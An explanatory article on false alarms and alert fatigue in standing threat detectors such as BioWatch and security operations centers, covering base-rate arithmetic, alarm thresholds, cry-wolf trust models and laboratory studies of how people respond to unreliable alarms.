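# False alarms and alert fatigue in standing threat detection systems

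## What a standing detection system does and how it errs

A standing threat detection system monitors indefinitely for a harmful event that almost never happens. Examples include household smoke detectors, tornado warning services, and software that searches a company's network for intruders. Harmless events outnumber real threats so heavily that most alarms are false, and the people who have to answer them soon learn this. Researchers and auditors have asked how that knowledge affects the response to a real threat. They have also asked how strong the evidence should be before a detector raises an alarm, since each false alarm may reduce responders' trust. The problem is commonly called "alert fatigue", though the term covers more than one thing.

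The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started BioWatch in 2003 to detect airborne organisms that could serve as weapons. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* lists the program as running in 32 US metropolitan areas in 2025. Pumps draw air through filters around the clock. Staff collect each filter by hand, usually once a day, and take it to a public health laboratory, which tests it for the DNA of a handful of these organisms. Laboratories declared 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014. None had any link to an attack, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

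In the second example, an analyst in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's computer systems, spends the shift working through software-generated reports of possible intrusions. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven SOCs. One estimated that 99% of the reports were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." Nobody in the study measured the rate, but the complaint was common.

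### From sensor to response

Both systems work as a chain: a sensor, a threshold, an alarm, verification, a decision and a response.

In BioWatch, the sensor is the filter together with a laboratory test, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to read. The threshold is the number of copying rounds the laboratory allows before it calls a sample negative. According to GAO, a higher limit detects fainter traces of the target but also raises the chance of a positive from DNA from something else. One positive test for an agent is the alarm. The laboratory then verifies it with several more tests on other stretches of the agent's DNA. For most agents, three of these must be positive, according to the National Academies' invited paper *Current Quality Assurance (QA) Approach* (2018). If they are, the laboratory declares a BioWatch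 Actionable Result (BAR), and a local committee of health officials and first responders decides whether the public is in danger and what to do.

In a SOC the sensors are logs and traffic monitors. The threshold is a rule that staff have written or tuned, such as a signature that matches known malware or a limit a little above the normal level of traffic. Central software combines the signals from several tools and sends the resulting alarm to an analyst. (An alarm that reaches a person is an alert, though SOC staff often use "alert" for the output of a single tool and "alarm" for what the central software produces from several.) The analyst verifies the alarm by checking, for instance, whether the activity is still going on and what the server was running at the time. Someone else may then decide how to respond. A SOC that monitors other companies' networks for a fee often has no authority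 to shut anything down, so it notifies the customer, who decides.

The order of verification and alerting affects who bears the burden of false alarms. BioWatch's laboratories verify a finding before a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR) goes to the local committee, whereas analysts in a security operations center (SOC) receive the alert first and must verify it themselves.

Stopping a false alarm takes more work the later it is caught. If the threshold stops it, nobody spends any time on it, but a stricter threshold also misses more real threats. Stopping it at verification takes laboratory work or an analyst's attention. BioWatch allows up to 24 hours for sampling, four for transport and eight for testing, so a false alarm rejected at verification has taken at most eight hours in the laboratory.

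The effects of deciding how to respond to a BAR are harder to estimate. Officials have to judge whether there was an attack, whom to treat, whether people should leave the area and what to tell the public. Helpful data from further sampling and disease surveillance may take one to two days to arrive, according to the National Academies' *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), an expert committee's evaluation of the program. Waiting does little harm if the alarm is false, but a great many people could die if it is true. The Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012) reported that officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would not rush out medicine until follow-up sampling had confirmed a BioWatch warning. The newspaper pointed out that this delay undercuts the program's rationale of treating people quickly.

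A false alarm does far more harm if it reaches the last step, a full response to an attack. That could mean getting drugs to several million people within two or three days. In an airport, it could mean evacuating terminals and grounding flights, which federal officials feared enough to shelve their plans for BioWatch in airports. By 2012, state and local officials had apparently never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicine because of a BioWatch false alarm, according to the newspaper's investigation as summarized in CIDRAP News' *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012).

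An alarm can trigger a response without a person reviewing it first. Security tools can delete a suspicious file automatically, for example. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most SOCs avoid this because so many alarms are false that automatic responses would keep disrupting ordinary business. False alarms are therefore one reason to have a person review alarms, and they also wear down that person's attention. Some reviewers also have reasons to pass alarms on. One interviewee said that analysts who serve outside customers are mostly afraid of failing to report something, so they report a lot "to be on the safe side". The customer then has to sort the real threats from the false alarms.

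### Four outcomes and two ratios

At any moment the threat is either present or absent, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent. That gives four outcomes. A well-known historical set of numbers comes from the American meteorologist John Finley, who published tornado forecasts in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching example from an Australian weather research center, sets them out like this:

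| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct silences) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. Finley forecast a tornado on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one, a rate of 2.6%. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false, which for Finley was 72 of 100, or 72%. Both figures count the same 72 false alarms, but they differ greatly because occasions without a tornado were far more common than warnings. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 28%. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

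Suppose tornadoes were ten times rarer and Finley's skill stayed the same. Some 2,800 occasions would include about five tornadoes. He would catch about three of them and still raise about 73 false alarms, so the false alarm ratio would rise to roughly 96% while the false positive rate stayed the same. (Bayes' rule gives the general relation.) BioWatch is an extreme case. Alexander Garza, then chief medical officer of DHS, counted 37 detections of naturally occurring organisms in 7 million tests, as CIDRAP News reported. If these are treated as false alarms, the false positive rate is about five in a million. Other counts are higher, but even GAO's 149 over the same 7 million tests gives only about 21 in a million. The false alarm ratio is 100% on every count, since no detection has come from an attack.

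A manufacturer who quotes the rate and a health officer who quotes the ratio can therefore both be right about the same machine. Even specialists confuse the two terms. *False alarm rate* is another name for the false positive rate, but it looks much like *false alarm ratio*. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a correction by researchers who had confused the two in their own earlier article. They also checked 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used the terms and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions. Any percentage of "false alarms" in this literature is hard to interpret without knowing what the author divided by.

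Anyone can improve the false alarm ratio by raising fewer alarms. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for weather forecasters, warns that this risks more misses, which the ratio does not count. Forecasters can at least learn of the tornadoes they missed. BioWatch has no known attack in its record, so the "threat present" column of its table is empty. Its daily operation reveals false alarms but cannot show how many attacks it would catch. No one can release live agents over a city to find out, so DHS has had to estimate this from chamber tests and harmless stand-ins.

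### What counts as a false alarm

Garza did not accept that his 37 detections were false positives. He compared BioWatch to a smoke detector, which goes off for burnt toast as well as for a house fire. The dispute over the term "false positive" involves three different situations.

Sometimes the detector is wrong. An analyst at a security operations center (SOC) described a customer who sells "drop tables", apparently a kind of fold-down furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off a false alarm for a database attack. A rule that checks where the words occur would fix this, but the analyst said the SOC could not just turn the existing rule off.

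In other cases the detector correctly reports the activity it was built to find, but the activity is harmless or at least tolerated. Security staff call this a benign trigger. For example, many companies run outdated versions of Java, a common software platform, and a rule that looks for vulnerable versions will flag them every time. Another SOC saw a flood of unusual network traffic from a new security tool that colleagues had installed without telling the analysts. Rewriting the detection rule would not help in these cases, because the rule works. The analysts needed notice of the change, or a record that the company had decided to tolerate its old Java. Such a record can become a suppression rule, which stops the alarms for a named pattern. Suppression is risky, since old Java remains vulnerable and activity that was benign when someone last checked may not be benign now. Alahmadi and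 colleagues conclude that benign triggers make up most of what analysts call false positives, though they base this on interviews with practitioners and did not count alarms.

DHS claims that BioWatch's positives belong to the last situation, in which the test correctly identified the organism but there was no attack. The program's first positive, in the Houston area in 2003, fits this description. The sensors picked up signs of *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia, and Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny* attributes the reading to organisms naturally present in the environment. In such a case, an official needs to know what normally lives in the local soil and air, along with anything from weather records or intelligence that bears on an attack.

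Whether a BioWatch detection counts as a false positive depends on what it is taken to show. GAO reports that most of the 149 BioWatch Actionable Results (BARs) came from the tests for *F. tularensis*, and that these have been attributed to a harmless relative of the bacterium. Related species can share the stretch of DNA that a test detects, so DHS is right that the tests found the DNA they were designed to match. But many of the results were wrong as signs of the dangerous species, and all of them were wrong as signs of an attack. The National Academies committee judged the detections by whether there had been an attack and called them false positives "from an operational perspective". The National Academies' *Glossary* also defines a BAR false positive as a BAR declared when no bioterrorist attack has occurred.

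That test seems right for studying the people who respond, because a health officer called in for a harmless soil bacterium was called in needlessly, whichever species it was. But anyone trying to repair the detector has to distinguish the three situations.

### Why an alert goes unanswered

A real alert can go unanswered for at least three reasons, and the outcome looks the same from outside in each case.

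Responders may have stopped believing the source because earlier alarms proved false, and so respond less, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Some health officials told the National Academies committee that they would probably not give out medicine based on a BAR alone and would wait until people fell ill. The committee attributed their caution to experience with the system. It also found that DHS had not always told laboratories how sensitive and specific the tests were, which would give a careful person reason to doubt the results even without any false alarms. A better test would therefore address only one of several possible causes of distrust.

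Staff may also leave alerts unopened because they lack the time. An analyst complained of signatures that fire constantly, so that "nobody's got the time to review all of them". This is overload, and it would happen even if staff believed every alert, as long as more came in than they could read.

Finally, someone may examine an alert and misjudge it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* reports a field study in which 12 employees of a working SOC looked at real alarms from their own systems and judged whether each meant a true security problem. They were right in 83% of cases. Unopened alerts can't explain the other 17%, because the researchers had put the alarms in front of them. The study is small, and the 17% is not a miss rate, since calling a harmless alarm dangerous also counted as an error. Missing context is one plausible cause. An analyst interviewed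 by Alahmadi and colleagues said that some customers classify their network diagrams, so the person judging an alarm may never see the layout of the network it came from.

Lost trust, overload and wrong judgments need different remedies. Restoring trust requires alarms that are true more often, or at least an honest account of how often they are true. Overload calls for more staff, fewer alerts or better prioritization. Context and training should help reduce wrong judgments, and a second reader may too. A higher alert threshold may ease the first two problems, but it won't help an analyst who lacks the network diagram. Hiring may clear a backlog without restoring trust in the alerts.

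In practice, these causes overlap. When the SOC analysts in the interviews could not read every alert, they began with the tools they trusted, so overload affected how many alerts went unread and past false alarms influenced which ones. Good records can still partly separate the causes. An alert that nobody opened during a backlog points to overload, one that an analyst closed within seconds on a quiet shift points to lost trust, and one with a page of notes and a wrong conclusion points to judgment. A survey that asks staff only whether they ignore alerts can't distinguish overload from lost trust, because staff will answer "yes" in both cases.

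## The arithmetic of base rates, thresholds and lost trust

As Finley's tornado forecasts showed, the false alarm ratio rises as the threat becomes rarer, even if the forecaster's skill stays the same. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of this effect for any detector. It uses three quantities: the base rate p (the share of events that are threats), the detection rate d (the share of threats that raise an alarm) and the false positive rate f.

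Among N events, pN are threats, and the detector raises an alarm for dpN of them. The other (1 − p)N events are harmless, and f(1 − p)N of those raise an alarm as well. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a company's software examines a million network events a day and ten of them are hostile, so p is 0.00001. The software detects 90% of hostile events and flags one harmless event in 1,000. On an average day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the PPV is 0.9%. An analyst would open about 112 alerts for each hostile event found, even though the software correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless events.

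Better detection hardly helps. If the software caught all ten attacks, the PPV would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to one in 10,000 would raise it to about 8%. For half the alarms to be true, f would have to be about 0.000009, or one false alarm in every 111,000 harmless events. Writing the rule in terms of odds makes the reason plainer:

odds that an alarm is true = (p / (1 − p)) × (d / f)

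An alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by d/f, which is 900 in this example. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, so they are still below 1 to 100 after an alarm. The detection rate, d, is already 0.9 and can't go above 1, so nearly all further improvement has to come from lowering f.

The rule also needs a value for p, which nobody knows for a threat that has never occurred. When p is very small, the PPV is nearly proportional to it, so a guess for p that is ten times too high makes the estimated PPV almost ten times too high.

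### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. The computers wrote about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records.

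With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a PPV of 66%. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the PPV would be 58%. Axelsson then considered a detector that raised 100 false alarms a day. Even if it caught both intrusions, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. By that time, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off."

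Axelsson compared the target false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of real detectors. Detectors that looked for unusual behavior had rates at least ten times too high. By his estimate, between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of the weaker systems' alarms would be true. Three systems came close to the target, but he left open whether they would do as well in the field. In the largest set of tests, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

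The arithmetic is sound, though its inputs are assumptions, as Axelsson acknowledged. The target also depends on what counts as one event. Axelsson grouped his million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day. Applied to single records, the same rate would mean ten false alarms a day. A vendor's false positive rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how many events the product will examine each day.

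Axelsson had less evidence for his claim about people, which was that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if too many were false, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships. From these he inferred that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

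### Where to put the threshold

So far d and f have been fixed, but the choice of threshold sets them both. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this choice with eye pressure, a sign of glaucoma. In their simplified figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some diseased eyes and wrongly flag some healthy ones. Lowering the cutoff to 20 catches more disease but also flags more healthy eyes. Reducing both errors at once requires a test on which the two groups overlap less.

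Plotting d against f for every threshold gives a trade-off curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The curve starts where the detector never raises an alarm (both rates are zero), rises steeply, then flattens towards the point where the detector always raises one (both rates are one). Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, and a better detector has a higher curve. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the plot to post-war radar research, from which Tanner and Swets brought it into psychology. David Green and Swets set out the wider theory, signal detection theory, in a 1966 textbook.

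Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5% might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. Acting at 2% might catch 95% and wrongly flag 50%. Whether the 2% threshold is better depends on the base rate. If one woman in 100 has cancer and a clinic screens 10,000, the 2% threshold finds 15 more cancers and flags 2,970 more healthy women, or 198 for each extra cancer. It is worth adopting only if missing one cancer is worse than raising 198 false alarms.

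The same comparison gives a general rule. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision in the same situation. The detector has picked up some evidence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence would be if there were a threat than if there were none. (At a pressure of 30 in the glaucoma example it is about 2.) Multiplying the prior odds, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio gives the current odds of a threat. An alarm is worthwhile if those odds are greater than F/M, which means raising one when

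likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a fuller version of the rule in 1954, which also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The likelihood ratio at the threshold equals the slope of the trade-off curve at the corresponding point, so the rule gives one best point on the curve.

A rare threat makes the first factor large and so calls for strong evidence, while a catastrophic miss makes the second factor small and calls for a low threshold. At the base rate of 1 in 100,000 from the first example, the two factors combine like this:

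| Cost of one miss, counted in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability of a threat that justifies an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | about 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.1 | 0.0001% |

In the second row, it is right to raise an alarm even when it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being false. A very high false alarm ratio may therefore result from a sensible threshold when a miss would be a disaster, and it does not prove that someone set the threshold badly.

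In the third row, where a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, evidence that points neither way is enough for an alarm. By this argument, the people in charge should respond all the time unless something reassures them. Nobody evacuates a city on that basis, because it is far too expensive. The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers, so Swets and colleagues suggest that a decision maker can set two or three thresholds on the same scale, with higher thresholds triggering stronger actions. For example, a low threshold could trigger a second look and a high one an evacuation.

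The harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm still have to be measured in the same unit. A screening example from the National Academies uses years of life. Early detection of a slow-growing cancer adds half a year of survival, and the risk from a false positive is equivalent to losing 0.05 years, so a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. There are no comparable data for an attack on a city, so anyone who wants a low threshold can justify it by assuming a large enough value for M, the harm from a miss.

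### When false alarms cost trust

The classic rule counts the cost of a false alarm once, when it happens. If the false alarm also makes people less likely to act on the next one, it has a further cost, which they pay when a real threat arrives. The simplest way to include this is to multiply the detection rate by the probability that people respond:

protection = detection rate × probability of response

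The response rates in this example are invented. A loose threshold catches 90% of threats, but it has produced so many false alarms that people act on only 20% of alerts. They therefore act on 18% of all threats (0.9 × 0.2). A strict threshold catches 60% of threats, and people act on 80% of its alerts, so they act on 48% of all threats (0.6 × 0.8). The strict threshold protects far better even though it misses four times as many threats.

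Now suppose people respond to 70% of the loose detector's alerts despite the false alarms. Protection rises to 0.63, which makes the loose threshold the better choice. The two settings are equally good when people respond to about 53% of the loose detector's alerts. The choice depends on the response curve, which is how likely people are to act on an alarm given how often past alarms were true. This curve has to be measured, and researchers have tried to do so in laboratories and with tornado warnings and hospital monitors.

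The shape of the curve matters as much as its general level. In the network with ten attacks in a million events, suppose a stricter threshold reduced detection from 90% to 60% and false alarms from 1,000 a day to 100. The PPV would rise from 0.9% to 5.7%. If people respond much more readily to alarms that are right one time in 18 than to alarms that are right one time in 112, the stricter threshold may give better protection. If they distrust both equally, the company has lost a third of its detections without gaining any trust. It would still save the work of examining 900 false alarms a day, which the protection formula does not include.

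Risk analysts were modeling this idea by the 1980s. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) included people's memory of how good earlier alerts had been in its model, and weighed the long-term effect of false alarms against the extra time an early warning gives.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculated how lost trust changes the best threshold for raising an alarm. They began with Aesop's shepherd boy, supposing that each alarm costs $60 because six villagers lose an hour's work worth $10 each. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. On these figures, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

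Roulston and Smith then assumed that people act on a warning only with probability q, which rises with the warning threshold. In their simplest case, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common and q equals the threshold, so people heed 30% of the warnings from a forecaster who warns at 30%. If protective action costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold is close to zero for a fully obedient public but 1/√3, or about 58%, for this less obedient one. For the villagers' costs, the best threshold rises from 10% to 59%.

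The protection formula helps explain the jump. In this simplified world, a 10% threshold covers 99% of harmful events, but people heed only 10% of the warnings, so protection is about 0.10. A 58% threshold covers two-thirds of the events, but people heed 58% of the warnings, so protection rises to 0.38.

Roulston and Smith noted that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the classic rule, but imperfect compliance could justify it. The close match with 58% shouldn't count for much, because they had no data on how the public behaved and set q equal to the threshold as the simplest assumption.

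The second version is closer to a standing detection system, because confident forecasts of the event are rare. It also varies how intolerant people are of false alarms. When protection costs 1% of the loss, and confident forecasts are common and people are only slightly intolerant, the best threshold is about 30%. Using that threshold instead of 1% cuts expected costs by more than half. But when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, choosing the best threshold saves less than 5%, because people act only on near-certain warnings and the forecaster can hardly ever give one.

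This second result matters more for detectors of very rare threats. In that case a high threshold is still best in the model, but most of the value is lost even then, and recovering it would take a better detector or a public that accepts more false alarms. Roulston and Smith described the relation between threshold and compliance as "poorly understood". They added that people also watch what their neighbors do, and that compliance may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time.

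Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated a town that faces possible floods for 1,000 years and whose trust in warnings changes over time. The better prepared the town is, the more a warning reduces flood damage. Preparedness depends equally on memory of past floods and trust in the warnings. In the standard setting, trust is measured from 0 to 1, rising by 0.1 after each correct warning and falling by 0.1 after each false alarm or missed flood. It stays the same in years with neither a flood nor a warning.

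*Socio-meteorology* (2021), the preprint of this work, covers the case in which acting on a warning costs nothing. If preparedness depends only on memory, the best policy is to warn at almost any sign of a flood. If it also depends on trust, a fairly high threshold does better, because false alarms increase the damage from later floods. In one run, a severe flood followed about ten years of repeated false alarms. The forecasters warned of it correctly, but the town suffered more damage than in the version of the model that left out trust.

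The threshold mattered more in towns with high levees, where floods were rare. Residents there had less memory of floods to rely on, and forecasters had fewer chances to regain trust. The best threshold also depended on how much trust each kind of error lost, and it was higher when a false alarm lost far more than a miss.

Under the trust equation, trust can only fall if the threat has never arrived, because there can be no correct warning without a real event. Ten false alarms would take trust from full to zero, and no number of quiet years would restore it. It is uncertain whether real people behave like this. Sawada and colleagues say that their account of trust is simple and not fully supported by data, and that researchers still dispute whether the cry-wolf effect exists for weather warnings. For instance, a health officer might gain confidence from a good explanation of a false alarm,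 but the equation cannot represent this.

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models the warning authority as a player with its own interests, which decides whether to order employees out of a building. In its worked example, the chance of a real threat is 0.1%. Under some conditions, the authority orders an evacuation whenever the signal indicates a threat, and sometimes when it indicates none. A high false alarm ratio can therefore come from the incentives of the person who passes on the alarm, even if the detector is good.

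Roulston and Smith advised forecasters to publish probabilities and let each user choose a threshold. A factory that can shut down cheaply could act at 5% while its neighbor waits for 50%. People may still treat a low probability as a failed prediction when nothing happens. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, though he had claimed only a 5% chance. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which numerical risks led to better decisions than a single best guess, though not optimal ones.

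### When the team cannot read every alert

Overload reduces protection even if everyone trusts the detector completely. Suppose a team receives N alerts a day, has time to read K of them and picks them in no particular order. Each true alert has a K/N chance of being among those read, so the team catches

d × K/N

of the threats, assuming that it recognizes every real one it reads. In the network example, the loose threshold produces 1,009 alerts a day. A team that can read 100 catches 0.9 × 100/1,009, or about 9% of attacks. The stricter threshold, with 60% detection and 106 alerts in all, lets the same team catch 0.6 × 100/106, or about 57%. Trust plays no part in the difference.

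When a team has more alerts (N) than it can read (K) and picks which to read at random, the number of threats it finds is K times the PPV. On a normally shaped trade-off curve, the PPV rises as the threshold gets stricter, so tightening always helps until N falls to K. After that, the team can read every alert, and further tightening only loses detections unless it also improves trust. Where overload and lost trust both exist, protection is the detection rate times the share of alerts read, times the probability that someone acts on a true alert after reading it.

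If the detector scores each alert and the team starts with the highest scores, reading the top 100 alerts has the same effect as setting the threshold at the hundredth-highest score. With the loose threshold and a ranked list, the team would catch between 57% and 60% of attacks instead of 9%. The loose threshold then does little harm, because the weak alerts are at the bottom of the list, and the team can read further down on a quiet day or after hiring another analyst.

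Ranking alerts by score works only if the score helps predict which alerts are true. Where threats differ in potential damage, the team should rank by probability times damage, or it will spend its day on likely but trivial incidents. Ranking may also do little for trust, since about 94 of the 100 top-ranked alerts in this example are still false.

If a team reads only the top of a ranked list, a type of attack that always scores low will go unread every day, though reading at random would eventually find it. Setting aside some reading time for a small random sample from the bottom of the list means fewer detections today, but it can show the team what the ranking is missing.

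### Why a second test may not help

A second test can remove most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the network software's 1,009 daily alarms go through a second test that detects 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms only 1% of harmless events. With independent errors, the second test would keep 8.55 of the 9 true alarms and about 10 of the 1,000 false ones, raising the PPV from 0.9% to 46%. A single test would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to achieve the same result.

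Independence here has a precise meaning. Among harmless events, those that fooled the first test must be no more likely than others to fool the second. In practice they often are, because both tests react to the same harmless cause. Suppose some of the first test's false alarms have a cause that always fools the second test too, while the second wrongly confirms 1% of the rest:

| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | False alarms left per day | PPV after the second test |
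|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 46% |
| 10% | 109 | 7% |
| 50% | 505 | 1.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Even a small overlap in false alarms removes most of the second test's benefit. If the two tests share a tenth of the false alarms, at least 100 will remain, however accurate the second test is otherwise. In the last row, the second test does slight harm because it rejects some real attacks and no false alarms.

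The relevant figure is therefore the second test's false positive rate on events that the first test has already flagged. Its rate on ordinary harmless events can be far lower and is a poor guide to how it will perform as a follow-up test. BioWatch's repeat tests have this problem when a harmless relative of the target organism carries the same stretches of DNA. Swets and colleagues similarly note that counting the same information twice when combining evidence doubles its influence and distorts the estimated probability.

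Human reviewers can share errors too. A second analyst who reads the first one's conclusion before looking at the alert is likely to repeat some of its mistakes, and two analysts who both lack the network diagram may make the same mistake. A useful second check adds new information, such as readings from a different kind of sensor or an answer from the person who installed the software.

Waiting can also bring new evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times to address the same dilemma Axelsson describes, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Waiting helps only if the later signals add information. A harmless program that repeats the same odd behavior every hour will produce many signals that add almost none.

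Finding out how far the two tests' errors overlap requires studying the false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) recommends analyzing them as deeply as true alarms. Analysts save a few minutes when they close a false alarm without recording its cause, but the company then cannot tell whether its second test is independent of the first.

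## Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms

The threshold calculations depend on how people respond to alarms that are often false, and the modelers had to assume that response. In a laboratory, a researcher can set how many alarms are true and count how many alarms people act on.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz announced threats to his participants and then cancelled them. The experiments in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984) start with a simple threat and move on to more complex situations, varying the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and the chance to take protective action. One chapter covers attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm, something the trust equation in the flood simulation could not represent. A study of driver warning systems, cited by LeClerc (2014) in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the idea some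 later support, as it linked tolerance of false alarms to the ability to recognize their cause.

### Answering alarms about as often as they are true

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students at the University of Central Florida worked on computer tasks while alarms interrupted them. Bliss made 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms true and also varied their urgency. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, which means they responded roughly as often as they expected alarms to be true. When a quarter of the alarms were true, these students answered about a quarter of them. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports the same 90/10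 split.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when a person can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, but someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If ignoring a real threat is ten times as bad as answering a false alarm, it is best to answer every alarm even when only 25% are true. A person who matches would then ignore three-quarters of the real threats.

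Matching is less damaging than the response Roulston and Smith assumed in their simplest case, where people heed 10% of warnings if the forecaster warns whenever the chance of the event is at least 10%. Those warnings would come true 55% of the time, so people who match would heed 55% of them. When protection costs almost nothing, the best warning threshold would be 33% with matching, compared with 58% under Roulston and Smith's assumption.

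### What people do while the alarm is silent

A detector's silence also affects behavior. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

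Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key.

One group had no help. The other three had an automated aid, a synthetic voice that said "one" when it detected a failure. For one group, the aid was always right. For another, it caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. For the last, it raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

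The table shows how well each group told failures from normal readings (d′, where higher is better) and how fast it responded to failures:

| Aid | d′ | Response time, all failures | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | no alarms |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

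False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid. They still paid attention to the alarms, agreeing with 93% of the true ones and only 35% of the false ones, so they were apparently checking the gauge before they answered. Misses had no such effect, as students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

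False alarms also reduced reliance, even though the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure and its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. Their tracking was poor even in these quiet periods, with an average error of 243, compared with no more than 131 for either the unaided group or the group with the perfect aid. Students with the miss-prone aid averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243.

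Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. Across all failures, the false-alarm group responded about a second later than the miss group. This is a very large difference, about 1.4 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test statistic. But one group had eight students and the other had seven, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5 standard deviations. The researchers had also removed one student from the miss group for unusually poor tracking, which improved that group's average on the tracking task.

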